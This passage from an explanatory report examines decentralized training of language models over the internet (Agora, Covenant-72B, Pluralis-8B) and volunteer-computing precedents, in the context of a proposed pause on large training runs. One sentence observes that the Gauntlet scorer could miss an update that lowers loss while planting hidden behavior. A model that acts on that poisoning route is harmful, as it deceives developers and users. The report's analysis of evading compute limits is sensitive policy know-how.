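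The main test trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight 24-gigabyte cloud GPUs, one layer each, over simulated links. At 80 megabits per second, the compressed model processed 592 tokens per second, nearly as many as an uncompressed one at 100 gigabits per second (603). Without compression, the model processed only 36 tokens per second on the slow links. After 12 hours, the perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.0 for the compressed model and 23.1 for the uncompressed one on fast links. Results were also comparable for a 640-million-parameter model over a longer run of 12 billion tokens. The largest test split an 8-billion-parameter model over 64 GPUs in four regions, with some links as slow as 60 megabits per second, and matched the speed of the same number of GPUs in one region.

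Macrocosmos AI, a competing company, tested the method independently in *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026). Pluralis had released no code, so the researchers rebuilt the method from its description. They found that it trained a 2-billion-parameter model less well than their own design, which adds a small network before each link that learns to compress the activations and another after the link that learns to expand them. After training on 26 billion tokens, a model with their design and 128-fold compression had a perplexity of 21.77, compared with 21.75 for an uncompressed model.

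That comparison favors the compressed model, which used Muon, a newer optimizer, while the uncompressed one used AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues show that Muon trains uncompressed models faster too, so the better optimizer may hide some of the harm from compression. Models trained with Muon were also harder to compress, because their activations spread over more dimensions. In a 12-hour test on eight GPUs with 80-megabit links, the best compressed model reached a loss of 3.98, against 3.86 for an uncompressed one on fast links and 5.28 for an uncompressed one on slow links. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), another Pluralis paper, calls decentralized pipeline training "now well established", but these direct comparisons only cover models with up to a few billion parameters.

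### How Agora copes with unreliable nodes

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Pluralis built around subspace compression and published in July 2026. Pluralis used the system to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over the internet, and tested parts of the system separately.

In Agora, each GPU node holds one stage of the model. Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU, carry each sequence from stage to stage. For every stage, a trainer picks the node with the least work relative to its speed, so a node half as fast gets about half as many sequences. If a node fails, the trainer tries another and avoids the failed one for a while. New nodes start at the back of the queue. In an earlier Pluralis run they started at the front, and Snewin reports that slow machines joining and leaving then slowed the whole network.

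Nodes that hold the same stage train on different text, so their weights drift apart. Every 20 steps they average a different 5% of their weights, which covers all of them in 400 steps. One layer of Pluralis-8B has about 310 million weights. Sending them all at 32 bits each would take about 50 seconds at 200 megabits per second, while sending 5% takes about 2.5 seconds.

The averaging runs in the background, and the nodes keep training in the meantime. If a node simply copied in the average when it arrived, it would erase whatever it had just learned. Instead it adds the difference between the average and the value it originally sent:

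new weight = current weight + (average − value sent)

Suppose a node sends a weight of 1.00 and continues training, raising it to 1.02, before it receives an average of 0.90. Its new weight is 0.92, which keeps the 0.02 it gained while waiting.

Because the copies of a stage differ, activation gradients have to return to the node that processed the sequence in the forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues let the gradients go to any node with that stage, the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model was about 0.4 higher by step 8,000.

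A node that joins late starts with outdated weights. It spends 400 steps receiving averages without contributing to them, then another 100 processing text to warm up its optimizer. Nodes that fail two out of three averaging rounds remove themselves.

Agora still depends on reliable machines. Pluralis's own nodes calculate all the averages and run the first and last stages. For the public run, Pluralis required outside nodes to have 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory (typical gaming PCs have 16 or 32), download speeds of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The team chose the network limits after simulating 16 outside nodes. At 200 megabits per second, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete, and incomplete rounds were more common at 100 and 50. Even the incomplete rounds delivered nearly all the data.

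### Tests with slow and failing nodes

Avraham and colleagues tested two kinds of disruption on a 1-billion-parameter model split into four stages, with up to 16 nodes per stage. Every node used an L40S, a professional GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

To test unequal speeds, the team slowed the network connections of some nodes until they processed about a half, a quarter or a tenth as much text as the busiest node in their stage. Nodes joined about 87 times and left as often. The loss generally followed that of a run with equal nodes and no departures. The team then added 36 nodes with 80-millisecond delays. Averaging rounds took up to 277 seconds, seven of the new nodes dropped out, and the model learned more slowly until the network recovered.

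Training worked despite a 10-to-1 spread in node speed, but a node at the slow end did only a tenth of the work. The test didn't vary the GPUs, so it provides little evidence about cards with less memory or older chips.

The second test kept speeds equal and made nodes fail during averaging. Some hung while sending their weights and others quit partway through, at rates rising from one round in five to every round. Learning slowed most between about steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than roughly 85% of the expected nodes were completing each round. Once the faulty nodes were gone, the loss fell faster again, from 3.04 at around step 14,000 to 2.97 at the end. The 85% threshold comes from a single run in which the type and rate of failure changed, so it could well be different for another model or a longer interval between rounds.

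Most of the 1-billion-parameter tests ran for about 10,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. A test of that length uses about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the standard formula, about a fortieth of the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring.

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models will be easier to train this way, since the square-cube law reduces the bandwidth needed per unit of computation. The subspace may also grow more slowly than the model. They used 40 dimensions for a width of 2,048 and about 51 for a width of 5,120, although they decline to infer a law from two cases. But a large model on small cards needs more stages, and each one adds a trip to the trainer and back. Every sequence must also pass through every stage, so the stage with the least capacity limits the others, and adding nodes elsewhere doesn't help.

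### Placing experts on different nodes

A mixture-of-experts model replaces parts of its layers with many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The work can therefore also be divided by putting the experts on different machines. Epoch AI traces the idea of using volunteers' machines this way to Learning@home, a 2020 design by Ryabinin and Gusev. Ryabinin and colleagues later noted that the design needed network links of at least 1 gigabit per second.

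Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, avoid sending tokens between machines. Every node keeps a copy of the whole model but trains only its own experts and the parts that all tokens use. The other experts stay frozen until the nodes exchange updates. If S is the number of shared parameters, E the number in all experts and Eᵢ the number in node i's experts, the node has to store

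4S + E + 3Eᵢ

numbers instead of DiLoCo's 4S + 4E. For a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 experts on 16 nodes, this reduced memory from 55 gigabytes per node to 35, including intermediate results, and traffic by a third. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model over the internet on 16 separate 48-gigabyte GPUs, and it performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute budgets.

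Memory use can only fall so far, because each node still stores every expert. Even 35 gigabytes is too much for a 5090, and a frozen 16-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, would take over 1,300. The method also wastes some training, because a frozen expert learns nothing from the tokens sent to it. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly blend similar experts early in training.

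A pipeline would remove the need for full copies, but mixture-of-experts models gain less from the square-cube law. Each token uses only a few experts, so a stage does less computing per number it sends than a conventional stage that fills the same memory. Ramasinghe and colleagues and Aboudib and colleagues tested compression on conventional models based on Llama 3, in which every token uses all the layers' weights.

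## Training runs carried out over the internet

Several companies have used these methods to train models on machines they do not own. The runs in the table were all pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The FLOP totals come from the standard formula, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis measured.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
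|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | nodes of approved participants |
| Pluralis 7.5B | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 17 nodes at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
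| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 60 contributor nodes at a time, plus Pluralis's own |

Prime Intellect, a company that builds networks for decentralized training, trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and 8-bit pseudo-gradients. Only approved participants could join. Nodes trained for about 38 minutes, then synchronized for 8.3 minutes, so they spent about 82% of the time training. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount of compute and came out around the same time. This rough comparison suggests that training over the internet reduced the model's quality only slightly.

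Nous Research trained Consilience with DeMo on its Psyche network, also with approved participants. The run used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Covenant AI later tested scored lower on all seven benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, it got 24.2%, about what guessing would give. The network may not be the cause of the low scores, since Nous included computer code and text in many languages in the training data, which these English tests don't measure. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would use the network for ablations, small comparison runs that help it choose a recipe for its next models.

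Pluralis recruited volunteers with consumer GPUs for its 7.5-billion-parameter run, some of whom had connections of only 80 megabits per second. Attempts to average weights between nodes often failed, and Snewin reports that some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. Pluralis let training continue anyway, and had the nodes average a small share of their weights every five steps.

### What Covenant-72B required of its participants

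Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. The run was permissionless, so anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of training, but each round used updates from at most 20 of them, and 16.9 on average. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of synchronization, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. At that pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days. The total compute was just under half the draft treaty's threshold for banning a training run.

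Participants needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips more than twice as fast as H100s. Eight B200s exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so each participant alone would have been over the treaty's limit. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that eight B200s rent for about $50 an hour, or $96,000 for 80 days. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which promotes a rival method, but the conclusion that almost nobody could join on those terms is hard to dispute. Covenant AI had fewer participants than planned and had to extend its training schedule.

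The participants' connections may also have been faster than *Covenant-72B* suggests. It gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Even after SparseLoCo's compression, one update to a 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take over two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 would take ten, but the reported synchronization time is 70 seconds. The figures fit better if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, for a combined download speed of about 4 gigabits per second. The method would still work at the slower speeds, since the GPUs would be busy more than 60% of the time even if synchronization took 12 minutes.

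Some coverage confuses training over ordinary internet links with training on ordinary people's computers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain infrastructure company, describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, correctly reports about 20 participants with eight B200s each, hardware that people don't usually have at home, and considers the model perhaps a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Covenant-72B shows that a couple of dozen data-center servers can train a large model together without a data-center network, but it provides no evidence about gaming PCs.

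### Covenant-72B against centralized models

Covenant AI compared its model with two centrally trained ones of similar size, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2 from the open-source project LLM360. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
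| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 and slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B, but it used less compute than either. By the standard formula, K2 took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while LLaMA-2-70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B.

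It isn't possible to tell from these results how much quality the model lost by training over the internet, because the three models differed in many other ways. Covenant AI used DCLM, a filtered collection of web text published in 2024, a year after LLaMA 2. It finished training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Better data could make any loss of quality from infrequent communication look smaller than it was, while training on fewer tokens could make it look larger. The models also used different tokenizers and training recipes. Covenant AI acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled and suspects that data and recipes explain most of the differences.

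K2 is the better baseline because its developers also published versions from earlier in training. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an early progress report on the run, compared the two models at similar stages and found Covenant-72B on target. But K2 was trained on different data. After both models were trained further as chatbots, Covenant-72B did better on competition mathematics (26.3% against 19.1%) and worse on grade-school word problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

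Both baselines are also old. By March 2026, when Covenant AI announced its model, matching LLaMA-2-70B meant matching a model from 2023.

### Scoring and paying strangers

Covenant AI could not inspect its participants' machines. Someone could have submitted random numbers and collected the reward, or copied another participant's update. The run relied on Gauntlet, a scoring system that works as follows:

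1. Each participant trains on assigned text and uploads an update to cloud storage that the others can read.
2. A program called the validator runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether they are still active and in step with the shared model.
3. For a sample of participants, the validator applies the update to the model and measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after.
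4. It does this with text assigned to the participant and with other text. An honest update should help more with the assigned text. If it helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score.
5. The validator combines the results with the participant's record from earlier rounds, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It then chooses whose updates to include.

In symbols, the score on a batch D is

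score(D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ′, D)

where L is the loss, θ the current weights and θ′ the weights after the update. Suppose an update lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.46 on the assigned text and to 2.48 on other text. The scores are 0.04 and 0.02, as expected from someone who did the work. A copied update would have no particular advantage on the copier's own assigned text.

An attacker could also submit a huge update to swamp everyone else's, so the participants scaled each update relative to the median size before averaging. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in a round and 16.9 had theirs included. The extra participants could quickly replace any who left. According to BlockEden.xyz, the system paid high-scoring participants in TAO. The payments depended on a public blockchain, which records who took part.

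Gauntlet is good at catching updates that make predictions worse. It would have more trouble with an attacker whose update improves predictions while adding hidden behavior, because its score only measures loss.

Pluralis screens participants before they join. In Pluralis-8B, a central program called the Authorizer checked that each machine was fast enough, reachable by others and running unmodified software. It then issued a signed credential that other nodes could verify on their own. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove participants by refusing to renew theirs. In the earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run, Snewin called the software check a weak form of verification, because a node might still send random gradients, which take less computation to produce than real ones. Keeping the averaging on Pluralis's own machines was a further safeguard.

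In June 2025, Macrocosmos let anyone join the training of a 15-billion-parameter model. Cruz writes that the system failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks, and the company went back to testing on a model a tenth of that size.

### Whose machines trained Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far on training with small GPUs. The run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. Pluralis limited contributors to consumer and workstation cards and the L40S, a data-center card. Over the whole run, 176 people or organizations contributed 330 nodes, with about 60 connected at any one time. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

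The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues divided this figure by the combined peak speed of all the GPUs, and the result was 63% of what a centralized system of H100s achieves with a model of similar size. At that efficiency, a pool with the same peak speed as a data center would process text at 63% of the data center's rate. The 63% figure doesn't measure how much the model learned from each token.

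To test how well Pluralis-8B learned, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model in a data center on the same text for a little under half as many steps. The reference reached a slightly lower loss. Both models used the same compression and infrequent averaging, so the gap measures only the harm from unreliable machines and connections, not any harm from the compression itself. Pluralis stopped after 60,000 of the 154,900 scheduled steps, having used about three times the compute of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

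RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of the contributor nodes over the whole run, but their share of the connected machines had fallen to about 40% by late June, when the L40S was the most common model. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of RAM, over 15 times as much as a typical gaming PC, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists cloud instances, small operators on GPU marketplaces and people with GPUs at home among the usual contributors. Consumer cards in rented servers therefore probably made up a large part of the pool.

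Pluralis also provided much of the computing power. The first and last stages, which it ran alone, accounted for 30% of the network's peak speed, and it kept four nodes in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 nodes had the same cards as its other nodes, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. Around the time the run opened to the public, Pluralis's dashboard showed the company's share as 92%.

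More people wanted to contribute than Pluralis would admit. Counted by internet address, 612 computers asked to join and 208 got in at least once, typically after waiting several hours. Pluralis could therefore have run a larger network, but only hundreds of computers asked to join, out of the millions of gaming PCs that exist.

Once a node met the minimum of 200 megabits per second, extra bandwidth didn't make it more productive. Network delay seemed to matter more. Nodes with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although part of the difference came from their GPUs, since the farthest machines were mostly gaming PCs.

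### Attempts at something larger

Covenant-72B appears to have used more compute than any other decentralized run up to December 2026. Other runs have trained models with more parameters but used much less compute. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B had 100 billion parameters, but the company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, having used about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. The run used 48 A100 GPUs that Macrocosmos rented in five American data centers, so it didn't involve volunteers or consumer hardware. While training, the network processed about 9,000 tokens per second, about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one building. At that speed, a full run of 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years.

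In September 2026, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens to test a new version of its system. By the standard formula, the run used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of Pluralis-8B's total.

The part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B planned a trillion-parameter model for May 2026. In April, the founder of Covenant AI left the network, sold about $10 million in TAO and accused a Bittensor co-founder of controlling it centrally. TAO lost more than a fifth of its value within hours. According to BlockEden.xyz, other participants restarted the system without its organizer, using its open-source code. Participants paid in TAO bear the risk of such crashes.

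From June to August, the same part of the network, now called Teutonic, held a competition instead. Participants separately trained the current best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, and any version that beat it by a clear margin replaced it. After 2,163 contests, Teutonic reported that the model averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The developers have not documented the training data or whether it contained benchmark questions, so the scores may be inflated. Participants exchange only finished models, so the method needs very little communication, but it doesn't combine their hardware, and each participant must be able to train the whole model.

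### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt counts according to how far it beats the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

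Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. If two of eight attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Generating attempts takes most of the GPU time. It uses fewer operations than calculating the gradients, but the model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one.

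Generating attempts also suits scattered hardware, because the nodes don't need to exchange anything with each other, and if one disappears, the run loses only its unfinished attempts. Each node downloads the current weights and sends back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up around 40 kilobytes, while the full gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 128 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Generating also needs much less memory than training: a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, while training it with AdamW takes about 512 gigabytes.

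In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the nodes generate attempts at tasks using weights that are typically two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a new version downloads. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing open model, with more than 800 nodes generating attempts. The company discarded groups in which every attempt had the same score, so the nodes had to generate more attempts. Epoch AI reports that generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model, or 80% of the total.

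Downloads can still be a problem, especially for large models. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes sending 9 gigabytes of weights to each Mac every few minutes for an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Each download would take six minutes on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. If the weights or the attempts arrive too late, training can become unstable.

Reinforcement learning also needs a pretrained model to start from. During a pause, people could use any existing open model, so the best one available would matter more than what they could pretrain themselves. For now, Prime Intellect can also train on centralized hardware, as it did for the larger INTELLECT-3.

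### How fast decentralized runs are growing

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training projects grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to December 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown about 5-fold a year. The largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralized ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI considered it technically feasible to train a frontier-scale model over the internet, but thought decentralized developers were unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade.

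Growth in 2026 seems to have been much slower. A 20-fold increase from Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the year, but Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.7 times as much as Consilience. If frontier training compute grew 5-fold over the same period, the gap between frontier runs and those carried out over the internet has widened to about 3,000-fold. This is a rough extrapolation, and a single large run could change it.

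The gap in speed also seems wider than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. But dividing the run's total compute by its estimated length gives only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, over 4,000 times slower than the data center. Epoch AI's figure may be based on the chips' theoretical peak speed.

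A pause would stop the frontier from moving, which would make it easier to catch up with. Even if decentralized training returned to 20-fold growth a year, it would need about 2.7 years to close a 3,000-fold gap, longer than the one to two years Buterin proposed.

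## How much computing power volunteers have contributed

People have lent their computers to projects that need computing power since 1996, a practice known as volunteer computing. The record gives some idea of how much hardware the public will contribute without pay. In 1999, about a million people volunteered for a project that searched for radio signals from extraterrestrials. For Pluralis-8B, owners offered several hundred computers.

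### Dividing the work into independent pieces

The 1999 project was SETI@home, based at the University of California, Berkeley. Its servers cut recordings from radio telescopes into work units, most covering 107 seconds of a narrow frequency band (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *SETI@home*). A volunteer's computer downloaded a unit (about half a megabyte), searched it for patterns such as regular pulses, and sent back a short list of what it found. The volunteers' computers never had to contact each other.

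In 2005, SETI@home moved to BOINC, a Berkeley platform that lets any research group set up a similar project. Every job has a deadline, as Anderson (2019) explains in *BOINC*, and if a computer misses it, the server sends the job to another. The deadline can be several weeks away, because no other computer is waiting for the result.

Some results are wrong because of overheated chips, software bugs or volunteers who fake work to earn credit. BOINC can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result only if their answers match. If they don't, a third computer does the job. Running every job twice halves the useful capacity, so BOINC gradually exempts computers with a good record from most checks. At SETI@home, this reduced the lost capacity to a few percent.

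Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, began in 2000 and uses its own software. A protein can go a long time without folding and then fold suddenly, so a single simulation might have to run for years. Researchers realized that they could run many short ones instead. If a protein folds at an average rate k, then M simulations of length t will catch about

M × k × t

foldings. Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average. Ten thousand simulations of 10 nanoseconds each should catch about ten foldings, as many as one simulation 10,000 times as long. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, note that this shortcut only works well for proteins that are either folded or unfolded, with no lasting stages in between. For more complicated proteins, researchers use the short simulations to build a statistical map of the shapes a protein takes and how often it switches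 between them.

Pretraining is much harder to divide, because the nodes have to keep exchanging updates. Covenant-72B's participants did so about every 21 minutes, while a Folding@home computer can work on its own for up to a few days. Pretraining also needs much more bandwidth. SETI@home's servers at first supplied all its volunteers through a 100 megabit per second connection, and later through a 1 gigabit per second connection. Five nodes downloading at Pluralis-8B's minimum speed could have filled the faster connection.

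Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is closer to volunteer computing, but the attempts can't arrive weeks late, as BOINC's results can.

### Actual and potential capacity

SETI@home received worldwide media coverage for about a year, and its number of volunteers declined once the coverage faded. Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000. Their combined speed still rose from 0.1 to 0.6 petaFLOPS (1 petaFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second), because computers became faster and the project started using GPUs. Korpela and colleagues estimate that SETI@home used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Training Covenant-72B took about 80% as much computation in under three months.

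Volunteer computing as a whole reached over 7 petaFLOPS in November 2010, according to *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010). By the end of 2018, Anderson put the total at 93 petaFLOPS, from about 700,000 devices with 560,000 GPUs. At least one large project has shrunk since then. Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures, averaged about 1 petaFLOPS in 2018 but 0.07 in a later count, from 23,000 computers.

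Anderson also estimated how large volunteer computing could become. There were more than 2 billion personal computers, and new ones had a peak speed of over 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Studies suggested that 5–10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that desktop computers are available about 60% of the time. Together, these figures give

2 billion × 3 × 10^12 × 5–10% × 60% ≈ 1.8–3.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second,

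or 180,000 to 360,000 petaFLOPS. That is 2,000 to 4,000 times what volunteers were actually contributing.

Most of the gap comes from low participation. The 5–10% applies only to people who have heard of volunteer computing, and 700,000 devices are 0.035% of 2 billion. The devices that took part also delivered much less than the assumed peak speed, averaging about 0.13 × 10^12 FLOP per second each, or 4% of what a new computer could theoretically do. Many were older or only available part of the time, and real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. Multiplying the number of gaming PCs in the world by their advertised speed would therefore greatly overestimate what a volunteer project could use.

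### Folding@home during the pandemic

Folding@home began simulating proteins of the COVID-19 virus in February 2020, when it had about 30,000 active users. Voelz and colleagues report that the number of users passed a million within the next month. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports similar numbers, but for devices instead of users and over just under three months. The National Science Foundation's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* puts the peak at 4.5 million volunteers, which may confuse volunteers with processor cores, of which there were 4.8 million. The project's director, Gregory Bowman, at first mistook the extra traffic for a bug. The servers struggled until technology companies offered cloud capacity.

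In April 2020, Folding@home reported a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI uses this figure as a guide to how large a pool for AI training could get. Other ways of counting give much lower figures.

| Method | Peak (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| Folding@home's website | 2,430 |
| Devices active within three days, x86-equivalent | 1,010 |
| Devices active within three days, native | about 500 |

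Folding@home can't measure its speed directly, because volunteers turn their computers on and off at will, and the computers contact its servers only at the start and end of a work unit. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that had taken part within three days, about 280,000 GPUs plus the processor cores, and multiplied the number of each type by an assumed speed. The website counts devices over a longer period, so its total probably includes more devices that had already stopped.

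The x86-equivalent figure is higher than the native one because it counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would have needed, and a GPU can do in one operation some calculations that take a PC processor several. This roughly doubles the total. The website's 2,430 petaFLOPS also appears to be x86-equivalent. Native speed is more relevant for AI training.

However, Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed slow hardware, crediting each GPU with 1.7 × 10^12 native FLOP per second, a third of what a good 2014 gaming card could do. The cards' real peak speed may have been several times higher. Even the website's figure, taken at face value, only matches the peak 16-bit speed of about 2,500 H100s.

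Few of the new volunteers stayed. By the end of October 2025, Folding@home was down to 25 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS, about 1% of its peak. It had passed 100 petaFLOPS before the pandemic, according to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*. If the website's assumed speeds for each device haven't changed, the 2025 figures imply about 6,400 active GPUs, compared with 280,000 in 2020. Figures for two dates don't show how quickly people left.

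### How long volunteers' computers stay

A computer that is available 60% of the time is useful for independent jobs but a problem for a pipeline, where every stage has to work. Suppose a model is split into eight stages with one home computer for each. If the computers come and go independently, all eight are available only

0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7%

of the time. With four computers per stage, every stage has at least one available

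(1 − 0.4⁴)⁸ ≈ 81%

of the time. Systems like SWARM and Agora can therefore cope with part-time machines, but they need many spare ones. Real computers are also not fully independent, since people in the same time zone tend to switch them off at similar hours. *Mining for statistical models of availability* (2009) analyzed records of about 230,000 SETI@home computers and found that only about 34% came and went truly at random. A scheduler might be able to predict some of the others.

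Computers also leave for good. An early BOINC study, *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, found that they stayed for 91 days on average. This is probably too low, because the study left out computers that were still active and counted some reinstalled ones as new. The average number of active computers equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by how long they stay. To keep 100,000 computers running, a project would therefore have to recruit about

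100,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 1,100

every day, or 400,000 a year.

Turnover for Pluralis-8B seems to have been much faster. About 60 of its 330 outside nodes were connected at any one time over 40 days, so the average node was connected for about a week in total. That isn't directly comparable to the 91 days for SETI@home, whose computers could be switched off for much of that time. Contributors who rented their hardware by the hour also had a reason to stop early.

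### Would people volunteer for AI training?

Volunteers bear most of the costs because they pay for the computers, electricity and internet connections. Anderson estimated that renting 1 petaFLOPS from Amazon would have cost $42 million a year, while a research group could run a volunteer project of that size for about $100,000. A gaming PC that draws 500 watts around the clock for 80 days uses 960 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $144 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many hobbyists could afford that but would notice it on their bills.

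AI training would also inconvenience volunteers more than BOINC does. BOINC runs most jobs at the lowest priority and limits their memory use, so owners hardly notice them. Training a large model can fill a graphics card's memory and leave little room for games. Few of BOINC's computers would have met Pluralis-8B's requirements anyway. They averaged 11.4 gigabytes of RAM in 2018, and Pluralis asked for 80.

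Many Folding@home users volunteer because they are curious about the science or know someone with one of the diseases it studies. During the pandemic, some said that contributing helped them feel less powerless. Others enjoy the competition. Folding@home and SETI@home both rank volunteers by how much computing they have done, and SETI@home's rankings led some people to buy powerful computers with several GPUs just to take part.

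An AI project could easily copy the rankings, but it would have more trouble finding a cause as popular as fighting a pandemic. Supporters of open AI models might well contribute, and some people might join a banned run to protest the ban. Other people would have less reason to contribute, especially if they shared the fears that led to the pause. Anderson suggested cryptocurrency tokens as another incentive, and Covenant-72B's organizers later paid participants in tokens. Payment can attract people who don't care about the cause, but they are likely to leave if the token loses its value.

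SETI@home and Folding@home relied on publicity and help from companies. SETI@home grew through media coverage. Early in Folding@home's history, Google put a sign-up button for it in its browser toolbar, and Sony helped bring it to the PlayStation 3. Even for legal projects, promotion by companies often failed. Intel, HTC and Samsung all released their own versions of BOINC, with no significant long-term increase in volunteers. Few companies would openly help a training run that a government had banned, and the record of these legal projects can't show how many people would take part in one.

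Music sharing is a better precedent for people taking part in a banned training run. Voelz and colleagues describe Napster, a service that let people copy music from each other's computers, as an inspiration for Folding@home. Millions of people used it despite copyright law, and after American courts forced it to close in 2001, many switched to similar programs. But Napster's users got free music for taking part. If the organizers of a banned run published their model, anyone could download it without contributing, so people would have less reason to take the risk.

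A ban would probably put off casual volunteers first. The project might then lose a smaller share of its computing power than of its volunteers, because enthusiasts with several fast machines contribute a disproportionate amount. In 2018, about 200,000 volunteers ran 700,000 devices, an average of three or four each. But surveys have found that most volunteers are middle-aged men who work in IT, and a criminal record could end their careers.

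## What happened to the GPUs freed when Ethereum stopped mining

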